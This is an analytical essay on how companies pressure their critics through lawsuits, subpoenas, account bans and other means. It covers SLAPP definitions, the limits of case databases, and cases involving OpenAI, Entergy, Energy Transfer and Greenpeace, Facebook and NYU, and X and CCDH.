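# Intimidation, legal pressure and safety risks facing critics of powerful technology firms

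## What counts as intimidation, and how far the records can be trusted

Corporate intimidation of critics is the use of lawsuits, legal demands, dismissal, surveillance, smears or violence to stop people from spreading findings a company wants kept quiet. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a process server went to the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Johnston was away and a roommate answered. Two subpoenas from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, then arrived by email. Recipients called the subpoenas intimidation. *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* (The Decoder) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this and tied the subpoenas to the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk.

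Both descriptions fit the same knock on the door. Choosing between them requires a definition of intimidation, and knowing how often such incidents happen requires accurate records of them.

### Who the critics are and what they can lose

A critic is anyone who publishes or passes on findings or opinions that a company does not want spread, whether or not they are hostile to it. What a critic has to lose depends a good deal on their position.

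An employee can lose their job and, in a small industry, the chance of finding another. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, opened a public post questioning the subpoenas with the words "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). An auditor assesses a company's systems or practices under an agreement that gives access and imposes duties, and the company can let that agreement lapse. Outside researchers study a product without a contract with its maker, so they are freer to publish than auditors, but they may have to pay a lawyer from their own savings.

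Journalists and campaigners depend on people who talk to them in confidence. The Midas Project had drawn on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees for a report on the company, and Field writes that full compliance with the subpoenas would have given OpenAI that material. Insurers later refused to sell Johnston legal cover, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. Residents who object to a nearby mine or pipeline can face physical danger. The Business and Human Rights Centre, in *Navigating a global crossroads* (2026), counted 53 killings in 2025 of people who had spoken out about harm linked to business, nearly a third of them Indigenous.

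Much of the pressure short of violence uses ordinary legal tools. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and libel is its written form. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other, and outsiders, to provide documents and testimony. A subpoena is a legally binding demand for either, and a non-party subpoena goes to someone who is neither claimant nor defendant, such as Johnston. A confidentiality agreement is a contract to keep specified information secret. All of these tools have legitimate uses, so the presence of one in a dispute is weak evidence of intimidation.

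### Three tests

An act is intimidation if it harms or threatens to harm a critic, happens because of the criticism, and is intended to silence the critic or other people, or will foreseeably silence them. The definition includes other people because of what lawyers call a chilling effect, when people hold back from lawful speech or research because they fear the consequences. For example, someone the company has never heard of can read about a lawsuit and drop a project.

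The silencing condition must cover only lawful speech. Otherwise, the definition would include a proportionate libel suit over a damaging falsehood. If a newspaper falsely reports that a factory owner bribed an inspector, then refuses to print a correction, the owner may sue. That suit harms the newspaper, exists only because of the article, and aims to silence the claim.

The qualification works less well in practice, because the lawfulness of a statement may stay in doubt for years. Civil suits against Croatian media that ended in a final judgment took an average of 1,557 days, or more than four years, according to the Centre for Democracy and Law Miko Tripalo's *Strategic Lawsuits Against Public Participation (SLAPP) in the Republic of Croatia* (2024). Even a publisher who is in the right has to defend the case for that long. A win in court also doesn't prove that the claim was proportionate.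 The Centre describes a Croatian judge who won 50,000 kuna from the publisher Narodni list over a critical article. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2018 that the judgment violated the publisher's freedom of expression. The award was two-thirds of what Croatian courts typically gave for the mental anguish of losing a brother or sister.

Purpose is even harder to establish. A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) burdens someone who has spoken on a public matter with the cost and strain of defending the suit. The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe, in *A 2024 Report on SLAPPs in Europe* (2024), concedes that calling a suit a SLAPP is "a value judgement", since an observer can only infer an improper purpose from the circumstances. The relevant circumstances are fairly concrete: a claim for a sum out of proportion to the injury, several suits over one article, and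 hearings that the claimant keeps postponing.

Whether dismissal for a real leak counts as intimidation depends on whether it is linked to the criticism. An engineer who sends a reporter the company's customer database has broken a duty that exists whatever the reporter writes. The dismissal does harm and will make colleagues careful about talking to the press, but it is a response to the leak. One test is whether the firm would have dismissed somebody who leaked the same sort of file for a flattering article. If the firm ignores flattering leaks, its stated reason looks like a pretext. This test does not work when the leaked file itself documents wrongdoing, because the leak and the criticism are then one act. In that case, the question is whether the law protects the disclosure.

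Abuse from a company's fans easily meets all three conditions. Threatening messages do harm, are sent in response to criticism, and predictably silence some recipients. The critic has been intimidated, but meeting the conditions doesn't show whether the company had any part in it.

### Who stands behind an act

Attribution is the question of who ordered, paid for, tolerated or merely benefited from a hostile act. The possible answers are ranked by how responsible the firm is, with "unconnected" at the bottom. "Unknown" is used when there isn't enough evidence to decide.

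| Rung | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by the firm | Someone with authority in the company decided on the act | Court papers in the firm's name, instructions, payments |
| Done by a contractor | A law firm, investigator or security company acted while working for the firm, perhaps beyond its instructions | Contracts, invoices, reports back to the client |
| Tolerated | The firm knew, could have intervened and did nothing | Warnings it received and left unanswered |
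| Done by sympathisers | Fans, investors or local supporters acted on their own | Known culprits with no contact with the firm |
| Unconnected | The act had some other cause | A police or court finding of another motive |
| Unknown | Nobody has established who acted, or why | |

Lawsuits and subpoenas are the easiest acts to attribute to a company because its name is on the papers. OpenAI never disputed that it had sent Johnston's subpoenas, and the disagreement was over its reasons. An anonymous death threat is clearly meant to intimidate, but the sender is unknown.

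State officials have no rung of their own, even though they appear often in the records. Where public information identified the perpetrators of attacks in 2025, the Business and Human Rights Centre found that 86% were state actors, usually the police, the judicial system or local authorities. The Centre names the projects and companies associated with the most reported attacks, among them the East African Crude Oil Pipeline and the Grasberg mine in Indonesia, but adds that naming them does not imply that they carried out the attacks. A company can still have a share in what officials do, so it helps to place each act separately. If a firm urges the police to disperse a protest and they beat protesters, the firm's request goes on the top rung, but a claim that it expected or tolerated the beating needs separate evidence.

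The same distinction applies to public accusations. According to the Centre, Musk accused Valerie Costa, an organiser of the Tesla Takedown protests, of "committing crimes" and spread false information about the funding of Costa's organisation. The Centre invited Tesla to respond, but it did not. Those statements count as Musk's own, but any threats from strangers who had read them would be classed as acts by sympathisers unless there was evidence that Musk or Tesla had encouraged the threats or knowingly let them continue.

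### Why lists of cases do not give rates

The Business and Human Rights Centre, one of several organisations that list attacks on critics, recorded 790 attacks in 80 countries in 2025. Its count for the ten years to 2024 passed 6,400, which one of its staff called "just the tip of the iceberg", as Mongabay's *Environmental defenders targeted in 3 out of 4 human rights attacks* (2025) reported. These counts include only incidents that became public. They do not show how likely a critic is to be harmed, because nobody has counted the critics whom companies left alone.

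The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, as the organisation was then called, set out its rules for recording attacks in *Design and Methodology of the Database of Attacks* (2022). Each entry needs at least two online sources that the staff trust. An attack on an unnamed group counts as one, as does an attack on one named person, so the number of people affected is higher than the total. The rules also admit cases in which the victim's work concerned a company but no source alleges that the company was involved, so the figure of 790 is not a count of attacks by companies. The database does not track unfair dismissal as a category, though some dismissals may be entered under labour headings. This is a serious gap for anyone studying technology companies, because employees who criticise them risk losing their jobs.

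The rules for inclusion also change over time. Since 2025 the public database has included cases where published sources name both the victim and the company and the victim has consented, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Human rights defenders database*. The rule is considerate, but any differences between entries from before and after it partly reflect the change in rules.

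Europe's main list of SLAPPs has a similar problem with trends. The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe finds cases by snowball sampling, in which member groups, journalists and targets report the suits they know of and lead it to other contacts. It counted 1,049 suits for 2010 to 2023, including 166 filed in 2023. A year later the total was 1,303, and the Association of European Journalists' *2025 Report* described the 167 suits from 2024 as an increase, though a difference of one is too small to show a trend. The total had grown by 254, so 87 of the additions were older suits that had only just come to light, and the figure for 2023 may also have changed. Roberts Lyer and Maassen, writing for the Council of Europe, report that business interests brought 42.5% of the 1,049 listed suits, but their share of all SLAPPs may be different.

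Many cases never appear on any list. The Coalition counts only lawsuits that courts have recorded, which leaves out articles that editors withdrew after receiving a lawyer's letter. It adds that such letters routinely forbid recipients to discuss them, and that many targets stay silent for fear of more. The Miko Tripalo researchers found that in most of the Croatian cases that ended in a settlement or a withdrawal, the court's decision did not give the reason, so the file doesn't show whether the newspaper gave in. Official reporting is especially likely to miss non-lethal attacks, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Hidden Iceberg report reveals scale of non-lethal attacks against defenders* (2026).

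The compilers also have their own aims. The Coalition is an alliance of more than 110 non-governmental organisations that campaigns for anti-SLAPP laws, and the foundation that prepared its report is named after Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who was facing 48 suits when she was murdered. Such groups will hear from victims who would talk to nobody else, but they also have a reason to count doubtful cases as SLAPPs. The Coalition did leave out suits it could not verify, and it screens out state censorship.

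Croatia shows how much the answer can depend on the method, because several bodies have done counts there. The Centre for Democracy and Law Miko Tripalo took the unusual approach of starting from court decisions, 1,333 of them from 2016 to 2023, in cases against media and journalists. It found at least one indicator of a SLAPP in 551 (41%) and two or more in 259 (19%). One indicator is a low bar, because a claim of ordinary size could supply it. The Centre treated any claim from €2,000 upwards as relatively high, while the median claim for non-material damage was about €5,300. The Centre itself warns that one indicator does not make a case a SLAPP, but the headline of SafeJournalists' *CJA* called the 40% "pure SLAPP".

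The Centre concludes that discouraging the media was a dominant motive for the civil suits, partly because only about 18% of them won damages. This inference is weak because more than 60% of the suits ended without a judgment, and a claimant may drop a case after an apology or on a lawyer's advice that it will fail.

Official counts are smaller. The justice ministry found 39 potential SLAPPs in 2023, 25 in 2024 and 20 in 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Croatia advances anti-SLAPP reforms, training and awareness-raising* (2025). But the 259 decisions with two or more indicators cover eight years, so they average about 32 a year, close to the ministry's figure for 2023, though the two counts may cover different stages of a case. The Council of Europe reports the decline as a positive sign, but it could also mean that newspapers had grown more cautious.

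Even the Croatian court study, the best of these sources, measures only the share of lawsuits that look abusive. It cannot be used to estimate a journalist's chance of facing such a lawsuit, because it does not include articles that drew no lawsuit.

An invented example shows how much the estimated risk depends on that missing number. Suppose ten outside researchers report legal threats from technology companies in one year. If 200 researchers published findings that year that embarrassed a named company, the risk was 10 in 200, or 5%. If the comparison is with all 20,000 people who published any research on technology products, the risk was 0.05%. A student choosing a field might reasonably use the smaller figure, while someone about to post a damning paper should use the larger. If three other researchers were threatened and kept quiet for each one who reported a threat, the figures become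 20% and 0.2%.

None of the lists gives the 200, the 20,000 or the silent thirty. A researcher who is threatened early enough may also abandon the project and publish nothing, and would then be missing from both the ten and the 200. If every critic in a field had been frightened off in this way, its list of cases would be empty.

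## Lawsuits meant to silence critics

Anyone who can pay a filing fee can sue a critic. However weak the claim, the critic must answer or risk losing by default. Lawyers and campaigners agree that some companies exploit this but disagree about which suits count as SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). A short dispute in Arkansas in 2026 is a useful test case for this disagreement.

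Jessica Kivell, a nurse in central Arkansas, filed a public records request about the power supply for a Google data centre in West Memphis. The state's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, sent her documents, which she passed to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. On 31 August the newspaper reported that Google would pay the electricity utility Entergy Arkansas $526 million towards a $1.6 billion solar farm. Entergy sued the next day. *An Arkansas Mom Obtained Public Records About a New Data Center* (Stern, 2026) lists the defendants as Kivell, the newspaper, its reporter and a second paper, the Arkansas Times, which said it had never had the documents.

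Entergy said the regulator had released trade secrets by mistake. It asked a federal court to forbid further disclosure and make the papers take down the details they had already published, as Platt and DeMillo reported in *Judge weighing whether to block Arkansas news outlets from publishing data center* (2026). American courts almost never grant prior restraints, which are orders that stop publication in advance. Judge Lee Rudofsky heard three and a half hours of testimony and argument, much of it behind closed doors. "I think you have a strong case here," he told Entergy's lawyers, but added that the First Amendment gave him "significant pause".

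The next day, the judge refused to issue the order. He said that some of the published information might include trade secrets, but that this did not outweigh the freedom of the press (Axios, *Entergy loses bid to block Google deal reporting*, 2026). Entergy then told the court that it would not seek a preliminary injunction, which would have lasted until trial, and that it planned to amend its complaint (DeMillo, *Judge denies effort to block Arkansas outlets from publishing details*, 2026). Two weeks later, it dropped the case (DeMillo, *Entergy Arkansas drops lawsuit over newspaper's publication of data center agreement details*, 2026).

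The two sides also disagreed about the total payments. Entergy said that the newspaper had counted only the first 12 months, and that $443 million plus at least $83 million a year for 20 years came to about $2.1 billion. The paper's editor replied that the $526 million figure came straight from the documents. A Google spokesperson gave the same figure for the upfront payments and said that monthly payments would cover the rest. A trade secret claim concerns disclosure, so a plaintiff can bring one over an entirely accurate article, and the lawsuit did not depend on which side was right about the total.

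### Three definitions

George Pring and Penelope Canan, professors at the University of Denver, coined the term SLAPP in the 1980s while studying lawsuits against people who had petitioned the government. Their original definition covers a civil complaint or counterclaim against private people or organisations, over communications meant to influence a government decision on an issue of some public interest. A typical target would be a resident who tells a planning board that a proposed factory will pollute the river. The definition doesn't depend on the strength of the developer's claim or on the developer's motive, so an observer can apply it from the court file. But it leaves out speech addressed only to customers or readers, and it also covers suits by people with a genuine grievance.

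The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024) protects public participation even when it is not aimed at officials, so a newspaper article can qualify. The directive covers "manifestly unfounded" claims, which a court can dismiss early, and "abusive" proceedings, which pursue unfounded claims mainly to prevent, restrict or punish public participation rather than to assert a right. Article 4 lists signs of abuse, including bad-faith tactics such as delaying the proceedings or shopping for a favourable court.

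A claim can be abusive even if it has some merit. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a claimant who demands a manifestly excessive sum for a minor injury that would justify modest compensation. Article 1 limits the directive to civil matters with cross-border implications.

South Africa's highest court had to decide whether to judge a defamation suit over criticism of mining by its motive or its merits. The Australian company Mineral Commodities, its local subsidiary Mineral Sands Resources and two of their associates sued three environmental lawyers, a social worker and two activists. They claimed 14.5 million rand over criticism of a proposed titanium mine at Xolobeni and an existing operation at Tormin, according to the Mail & Guardian. The six replied that the suit abused the courts because its purpose was to silence them, and that the court need not consider the merits.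 The companies said only the merits should count. In 2021 a High Court judge sided with the critics.

In *Mineral Sands Resources (Pty) Ltd and Others v Reddell and Others* (2022), the Constitutional Court of South Africa took a position between the two sides. It held that South African law does contain a SLAPP defence, as a form of the older rule against abuse of process, but that a defendant must address both the merits of the lawsuit and the motive behind it. The two are connected because a company that pursues a hopeless claim at great expense probably has some aim other than winning. The Mail & Guardian quotes the court as noting that both sides had conceded in oral argument that merits and motive each mattered, so neither was still defending its original position in full.

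The six critics had argued only about the companies' motive, so the court upheld the companies' objection to the critics' plea and gave them 30 days to seek permission to amend it. GroundUp's *Concourt hands critics of Australian mine partial victory* described the result as a partial win for the critics, since they could still raise the defence at a full trial. The parties settled part of the case in November 2023.

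Whether Entergy's suit qualifies depends on which of the three definitions is used. It is at best a borderline case under Pring and Canan's original definition, because Kivell contacted a government body to get records, not to influence a decision, and the newspaper was addressing its readers. If Kivell had sent the documents back to the regulator with a letter opposing the Google deal, a suit over that letter would have easily fit the definition, however strong Entergy's claim to secrecy was.

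The European directive would not apply to a dispute between Arkansas newspapers and Entergy, an Arkansas utility. In an equivalent cross-border case, a court would have to decide whether the company was genuinely asserting a right. The only purpose of the order Entergy requested was to prevent publication, but companies also use such orders to protect real trade secrets.

Under the South African test, Judge Rudofsky's remarks partly help Entergy and partly hurt it. He thought Entergy had a strong case, but the order it wanted faced a constitutional barrier that very few claimants overcome. Suing a newspaper that said it did not have the documents makes both Entergy's case and its motive look worse. Stern, director of advocacy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, calls the suit a frivolous SLAPP. The judge's comments are harder to reconcile with "frivolous" than with "SLAPP", at least if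 a SLAPP can have some merit.

### How a weak claim can succeed

A claimant with a weak case can still silence a critic who cannot afford the legal fees needed to win. As an example with invented figures, suppose a research group with an annual income of $400,000 publishes an accurate report about a company with annual revenue of $10 billion. The company sues for $1 million. Each side pays its own lawyers, as is normal in the United States, and the case lasts three years.

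| | Research group | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Legal costs per year | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Legal costs over three years | $450,000 | $900,000 |
| Yearly legal costs as a share of income | 37.5% | 0.003% |
| Chance of winning | 90% | 10% |

If the group fights to the end, its expected loss is $550,000, which includes $450,000 in fees and a 10% chance of paying $1 million. Even if it were certain to win, it would lose the $450,000. The company now offers to drop the suit if the group withdraws the report and promises not to repeat it. Unless keeping the report in circulation is worth more than $550,000 to the group, settling is cheaper than fighting, even though the group would probably win. The report may well be worth more than that to the public, but the group has to pay the legal fees.

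The suit is a poor way for the company to collect damages. The company would spend $900,000 on a 10% chance of winning $1 million, an expected loss of $800,000. But suppose getting rid of the report would save contracts worth $2.5 million. If the group gives in after a month, the company has spent about $25,000 to protect those contracts.

The threat is less convincing if the group refuses to settle. Assuming that the company can suppress the report only by winning, a trial would cost it $900,000 for a 10% chance of gaining $3.5 million, which is worth $350,000 on average. A group that knew these figures might hold out, expecting the company to drop the case. But the company would have a reason to continue if it expected to face other critics, because a reputation for never backing down could make the next one settle sooner. The group also has to decide without seeing the company's figures.

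Making the loser pay both sides' costs, the usual rule in England, is of limited help. The group's expected loss falls to $235,000, which is a 10% chance of paying $2.35 million. But its worst outcome rises from $1.45 million to $2.35 million, and it must still pay $150,000 a year until the court rules. A group with an income of $400,000 might close before it could recover any of its costs. Anti-SLAPP laws are meant to end weak cases before most of these costs arise.

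In Quebec, Barrick Gold sued three authors and their publisher, Écosociété, for defamation over *Noir Canada*, a book about Canadian mining companies in Africa. In 2011 a judge found the suit "seemingly abusive" and ordered Barrick to pay $143,000 towards their defence. The parties still settled, and the publisher withdrew the book. The authors said they had agreed only to end a legal battle of three and a half years. The judge had not ruled on the book's accuracy, so nobody can say whether the authors would have won. But the case shows that a favourable early decision and a six-figure payment may not be enough for a small publisher to keep defending a lawsuit.

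A lawsuit can also discourage people who aren't sued. DeMillo argued in a commentary on the Entergy case, *Press freedom shouldn't be a casualty in Arkansas' data center wars* (2026), that the suit could deter residents and journalists from seeking information about other data centres even if the company took no further action. This is a prediction, and the publicity could equally have encouraged more records requests. Still, Kivell's experience makes the risk easy to see. She used a public records law as intended, and within days of the newspaper's story she was a defendant in federal court because, by Entergy's account, an official had made a mistake.

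### Who sues and whom they sue

The main lists of SLAPPs reflect different ideas of who needs protection. The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe listed 1,303 cases at its latest count. It identifies them by signs of abuse like those in the directive, without waiting for a court to find them abusive. Most of the suits are for defamation, and journalists and media outlets are the most frequent targets. Businesses bring many of the suits, as do politicians and other public figures.

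In 2021, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre counted 355 cases since 2015 in which a business had taken legal action with the hallmarks of a SLAPP against people defending human rights or the environment. Mining accounted for the most cases, followed by farming, logging and palm oil, and nearly three-quarters were in the global South. Most involved criminal charges, which companies in many countries can set in motion by filing a complaint. Neither Pring and Canan's definition nor the European directive covers criminal cases, so using either would exclude more than half of these cases.

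The two sets of results differ in large part because they cover different cases. A network that includes press freedom groups will hear about libel suits against newspapers, while an organisation that follows land disputes will find suits involving mining companies.

The lists are a weak guide to how such cases end. For example, most of the Croatian civil suits against the media ended without a judgment, which could mean that the critic gave in, as in the invented example above, or that the claimant did.

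### Energy Transfer v Greenpeace

Energy Transfer, the developer of the Dakota Access oil pipeline, took its critics to trial and won. The case arose from protests near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota in 2016 and 2017. The company first sued Greenpeace in federal court in 2017 under a racketeering law. A judge dismissed that case in 2019, and within days the company sued Greenpeace USA, Greenpeace International and Greenpeace Fund in a North Dakota court.

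Energy Transfer accused the organisations of supporting trespass and property damage at the protests, and of defaming the company, for instance by saying that it had deliberately desecrated burial grounds. In early 2025, after a trial of more than three weeks with dozens of witnesses, a jury in Morton County awarded about $667 million. It found Greenpeace at fault for inciting illegal acts and publishing false statements that harmed the company's reputation, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026). Judge James Gion later cut the award to $345 million and entered judgment for that sum in 2026.

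Greenpeace asked for a new trial. It said the judge had admitted inaccurate and irrelevant evidence, that the jury instructions and verdict form contained major errors, and that the jury pool favoured the company. Many residents had bad memories of the protests, the local economy relied on the energy industry, and before the trial, people in the area had received mailers criticising the protesters. Greenpeace suggested holding a second trial in Cass County, which includes Fargo.

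Gion refused on 2 November 2026. He said that every juror had sworn to be impartial and that another long trial could delay other cases in Fargo for years. KFGO adds that he left Greenpeace's complaints that he had made legal errors for the appeal. His order therefore gives little independent support to the rulings Greenpeace disputes most. The jurors' oaths are relevant to bias, although people are not always aware of their own biases. The burden on the Fargo courts has no bearing on whether the trial was fair. Energy Transfer said the order confirmed what "a North Dakota jury unanimously found after a full trial". Greenpeace (2026) said it would appeal and still calls the case a SLAPP.

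A committee of lawyers and campaigners who observed the trial also concluded that it was unfair. Some members had a stake in such disputes, including Steven Donziger, a lawyer whom Chevron had sued over his part in a pollution case against the company in Ecuador. The committee's report is a useful record of what observers saw in the courtroom, but its verdict is close to what one would expect from people with that history.

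There is a good case that a suit that wins before a jury cannot be a SLAPP. A company needs some way to recover its losses when protesters damage its property, and the right to protest does not include a right to incite trespass. If a unanimous verdict from jurors who heard both sides cannot clear a claimant of abusing the courts, the term may come to mean only a lawsuit against an organisation one supports. The South African court's reasoning also favours Energy Transfer, at least for now, because its test requires courts to consider the merits and the company has won on them.

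A verdict, however, decides whether the defendant broke the law, not why the claimant sued or whether the amount demanded was proportionate. Kelcy Warren, then Energy Transfer's chief executive, told a television interviewer in 2017 that his primary objective was not damages but "to send a message". The remark is weaker evidence of an improper motive than Greenpeace's supporters, who often cite it as proof, suggest. Warren's stated message was that the protesters' conduct was unlawful, and deterring unlawful conduct is a normal purpose of damages. The size of the award is a better argument that the suit was abusive, because Gion himself removed nearly half of it, and under the European directive even a partly valid claim can be abusive if the sum is excessive enough.

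Verdicts can be wrong, as the European Court of Human Rights found in the Narodni list case. North Dakota has no anti-SLAPP law, so Greenpeace could not use one to test the defamation claims before trial. The jury heard those claims alongside evidence about damage at the protests.

A company's victory does not settle whether its lawsuit was meant to silence critics, mainly because one suit can combine ordinary claims with abusive ones. For example, a campaign group might cause $1 million of damage to a building site and also write a critical letter to the builder's banks. If the builder sued for $1 million over the damage and another $300 million over the letter, the first claim would be ordinary litigation. Winning it would not show whether the second was an attempt to silence the group. The findings against Greenpeace should be separated in the same way. A jury accepted the company's case,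 so "manifestly unfounded" is a poor description of it, but the defamation claims could still prove to be abusive. If the North Dakota Supreme Court upholds the defamation findings and the related damages, it will be hard to call the suit a SLAPP under any definition that considers the merits.

Entergy's suit was almost the reverse of the one against Greenpeace. It plainly aimed to stop publication, but it failed within days, and the company gave up before any court decided whether its trade secret claim was valid. Greenpeace has been defending itself for most of the time since 2017. American law partly explains the difference, because courts rarely forbid a newspaper to publish but will hear a claim for damages over what a speaker has already said or done. A company that wanted to wear down a critic would therefore do better to sue for damages than to ask a court to block publication.

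In 2025 Greenpeace International, which is based in Amsterdam, sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands, accusing the company of weaponising the American legal system. The case relies partly on the European directive, which allows people and organisations based in the European Union to seek compensation there for abusive suits brought against them elsewhere. By June 2026 the case was moving forward, according to *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* (Drugmand, 2026).

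The North Dakota courts have since tried to limit the Dutch case. After a decision by the state's Supreme Court in May, Gion ordered Greenpeace International in August to withdraw any argument in the Netherlands that the North Dakota suit lacks a legal foundation. He also barred it from seeking money that would offset the jury's verdict. Under the directive, an abusive suit must pursue unfounded claims, so if Greenpeace International obeys the order, it may have to prove abuse without being able to argue that the North Dakota claims are unfounded. Disobeying would risk penalties from the court that has already entered a $345 million judgment against the three organisations.

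## Legal threats against people who test systems or collect data

Entergy was able to sue over an accurate article because its complaint was about disclosure rather than falsehood. Technology companies can make similar claims against people who study their products. A company suing for defamation has to identify a false statement, but it can sue over how a researcher gathered evidence even if every finding is true.

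### Claims that do not depend on falsehood

American law offers companies four main claims of this kind.

| Claim | What the company must show | Research act that can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of terms of service | The researcher accepted the terms, the company kept its side, and the researcher broke a term and caused a recoverable loss | Copying public posts with an automated tool |
| Unauthorised computer access | The researcher deliberately entered a computer without permission, or exceeded it, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of qualifying loss in a year | Logging in to a data service with a partner's password |
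| Circumvention of technical locks | The researcher got round a measure that controls access to copyrighted work | Defeating encryption to inspect a program |
| Misuse of trade secrets | The information had value because it was secret, the company took reasonable steps to protect it, and the researcher obtained or disclosed it improperly | Publishing internal documents from an employee |

Contract claims are the easiest to bring, because researchers often need an account and must accept the terms of service to open one. These claims are usually weakest on the question of loss. In California, a claimant can recover only losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the two sides made the contract.

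The computer-access claim comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is mainly a criminal law, so a researcher may fear prosecution as well as a lawsuit. Lawfare argued that this act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act often fail to distinguish malicious hacking from good-faith research. It quoted an anonymous person who faced officers carrying machine guns after emailing people to warn them of a security incident. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

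Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking technical locks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that the ban hampered security researchers enough that they requested an exemption. The paper also warns that AI developers could use the computer-access law against people who get a model to behave in unintended ways, although applying the law to such attacks is complicated.

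Trade secret law is less of a threat to someone who only studies a product from the outside, because it generally permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product operates by examining it. The risk is greater for an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, or for anyone who, like Kivell, receives documents that a company considers secret.

### Letters and account bans

Most of these claims can stop research without reaching a judge. A company can send a cease-and-desist letter, which demands that the recipient stop and usually threatens a lawsuit. The letter has no legal force of its own, but a researcher without a lawyer may comply rather than risk being sued.

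A company can ban an account immediately without first proving anything, and the user may have to sue to have the ban reversed. Travis Brown, a software developer in Berlin, said in 2023 that he was suing X, formerly Twitter, for closing his account after he published findings about far-right influence on the platform, according to Silicon UK's *Study*.

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, researchers at New York University, studied political advertising on Facebook with the help of volunteers who installed a browser extension called Ad Observer. The extension copied the adverts Facebook showed each volunteer, along with Facebook's explanation of why that person was seeing them. Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts and cut off their access to its advertising data, but it did not sue.

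Facebook said the extension broke its ban on automated collection and gathered information about users who had not agreed to take part. It linked the shutdown to the privacy programme it ran under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. The company had some reason to be cautious. Volunteers could not consent on behalf of friends whose names appeared beneath adverts, and Facebook had agreed in 2019 to pay a $5 billion penalty over privacy failures that included apps' access to data about users' friends.

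That concern did not fit this extension well. The researchers said the other accounts belonged to advertisers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the code and said it did not collect personal posts or information about friends. A senior Federal Trade Commission official then wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook could still enforce its terms, but it could not credibly claim that the order required it to.

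A ban can also affect work unrelated to the dispute. Many researchers rely on a platform's application programming interface (API), which lets their software request data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that people who use both an API and scraping, the automated copying of web pages, may hesitate to publish scraped findings for fear of losing API access.

### X Corp v Center for Countering Digital Hate

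X went further than Facebook and sued a research group. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit based in London and Washington, had published a report accusing the platform of leaving up racist, homophobic and antisemitic posts by paying subscribers. X's lawsuit, filed on 31 July 2023, followed that report, as MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit* recounts.

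The data claims concerned earlier publications, chiefly *Toxic Twitter*, a report from February 2023. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company restored tens of thousands of banned accounts. CCDH estimated that ten of them would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue. It had used a scraping tool to collect 9,615 public posts from the ten accounts, and said so in the report. X's terms prohibited scraping without the company's consent.

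X also objected to CCDH's use of Brandwatch, a company that licensed X's data and sold tools for analysing it. CCDH was not a Brandwatch customer, and X alleged that the European Climate Foundation, which was one, had lent CCDH its login. X sued for breach of contract over the scraping. It also sued over the login, alleging unauthorised access and interference with its contract with Brandwatch. X did not sue for defamation, but it claimed "at least tens of millions of dollars" because advertisers had paused their spending after reading CCDH's work.

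Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's case against CCDH in March 2024, less than eight months after the company filed it. He wrote in the *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". The legal problem was that advertisers had reacted to CCDH's reports, not to the scraping. X's lawyer conceded that the company had not alleged any loss it would have suffered if CCDH had collected the posts and then thrown them away.

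The contract claim against CCDH failed for two reasons. CCDH accepted the terms in 2019, when it could not have foreseen that Musk would buy Twitter, restore banned accounts and lose advertisers over a report about them. The First Amendment also prevents claimants from recovering reputational losses through another type of claim to avoid the stricter requirements of defamation law.

The Brandwatch claims also failed for other reasons. Loss counts under the computer-access law only if it comes from technological harm, such as corrupted files, and X had not alleged any. X itself said the servers belonged to Brandwatch. Breyer also found that CCDH had not induced Brandwatch to break its contract, because any failure to secure the data must have happened before CCDH logged in.

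X's lawyer argued instead that the case was about users' privacy, according to Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor*. X told the judge that people expect to be able to edit or delete their posts, which they cannot do once somebody has copied them. This is a real concern for an ordinary user who regrets a post, but the argument is much less convincing for ten accounts whose posts had been displayed 2.5 billion times, by CCDH's count. X was also not seeking compensation for any harm to users.

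The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) pointed out in a supporting brief that if CCDH had praised X, there would have been no damages and no lawsuit. This is strong evidence that X was responding to the criticism. X has a better argument about the borrowed password, since a company has a legitimate interest in who can log in to data it has licensed. But X sought the same sum over the password as over the scraping, both times for lost advertising.

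The ruling gives other researchers less protection than the result suggests. At that stage Breyer had to assume that X's factual allegations were true, so he did not decide whether CCDH's figures were right. He also left open whether CCDH's method counted as scraping under the terms and whether the ban on scraping was enforceable. A researcher who opens an account after reading about this case may find it harder to argue that X's losses were unforeseeable. The constitutional argument would still apply to lost advertising, but it would not protect a researcher whose software overloaded X's servers.

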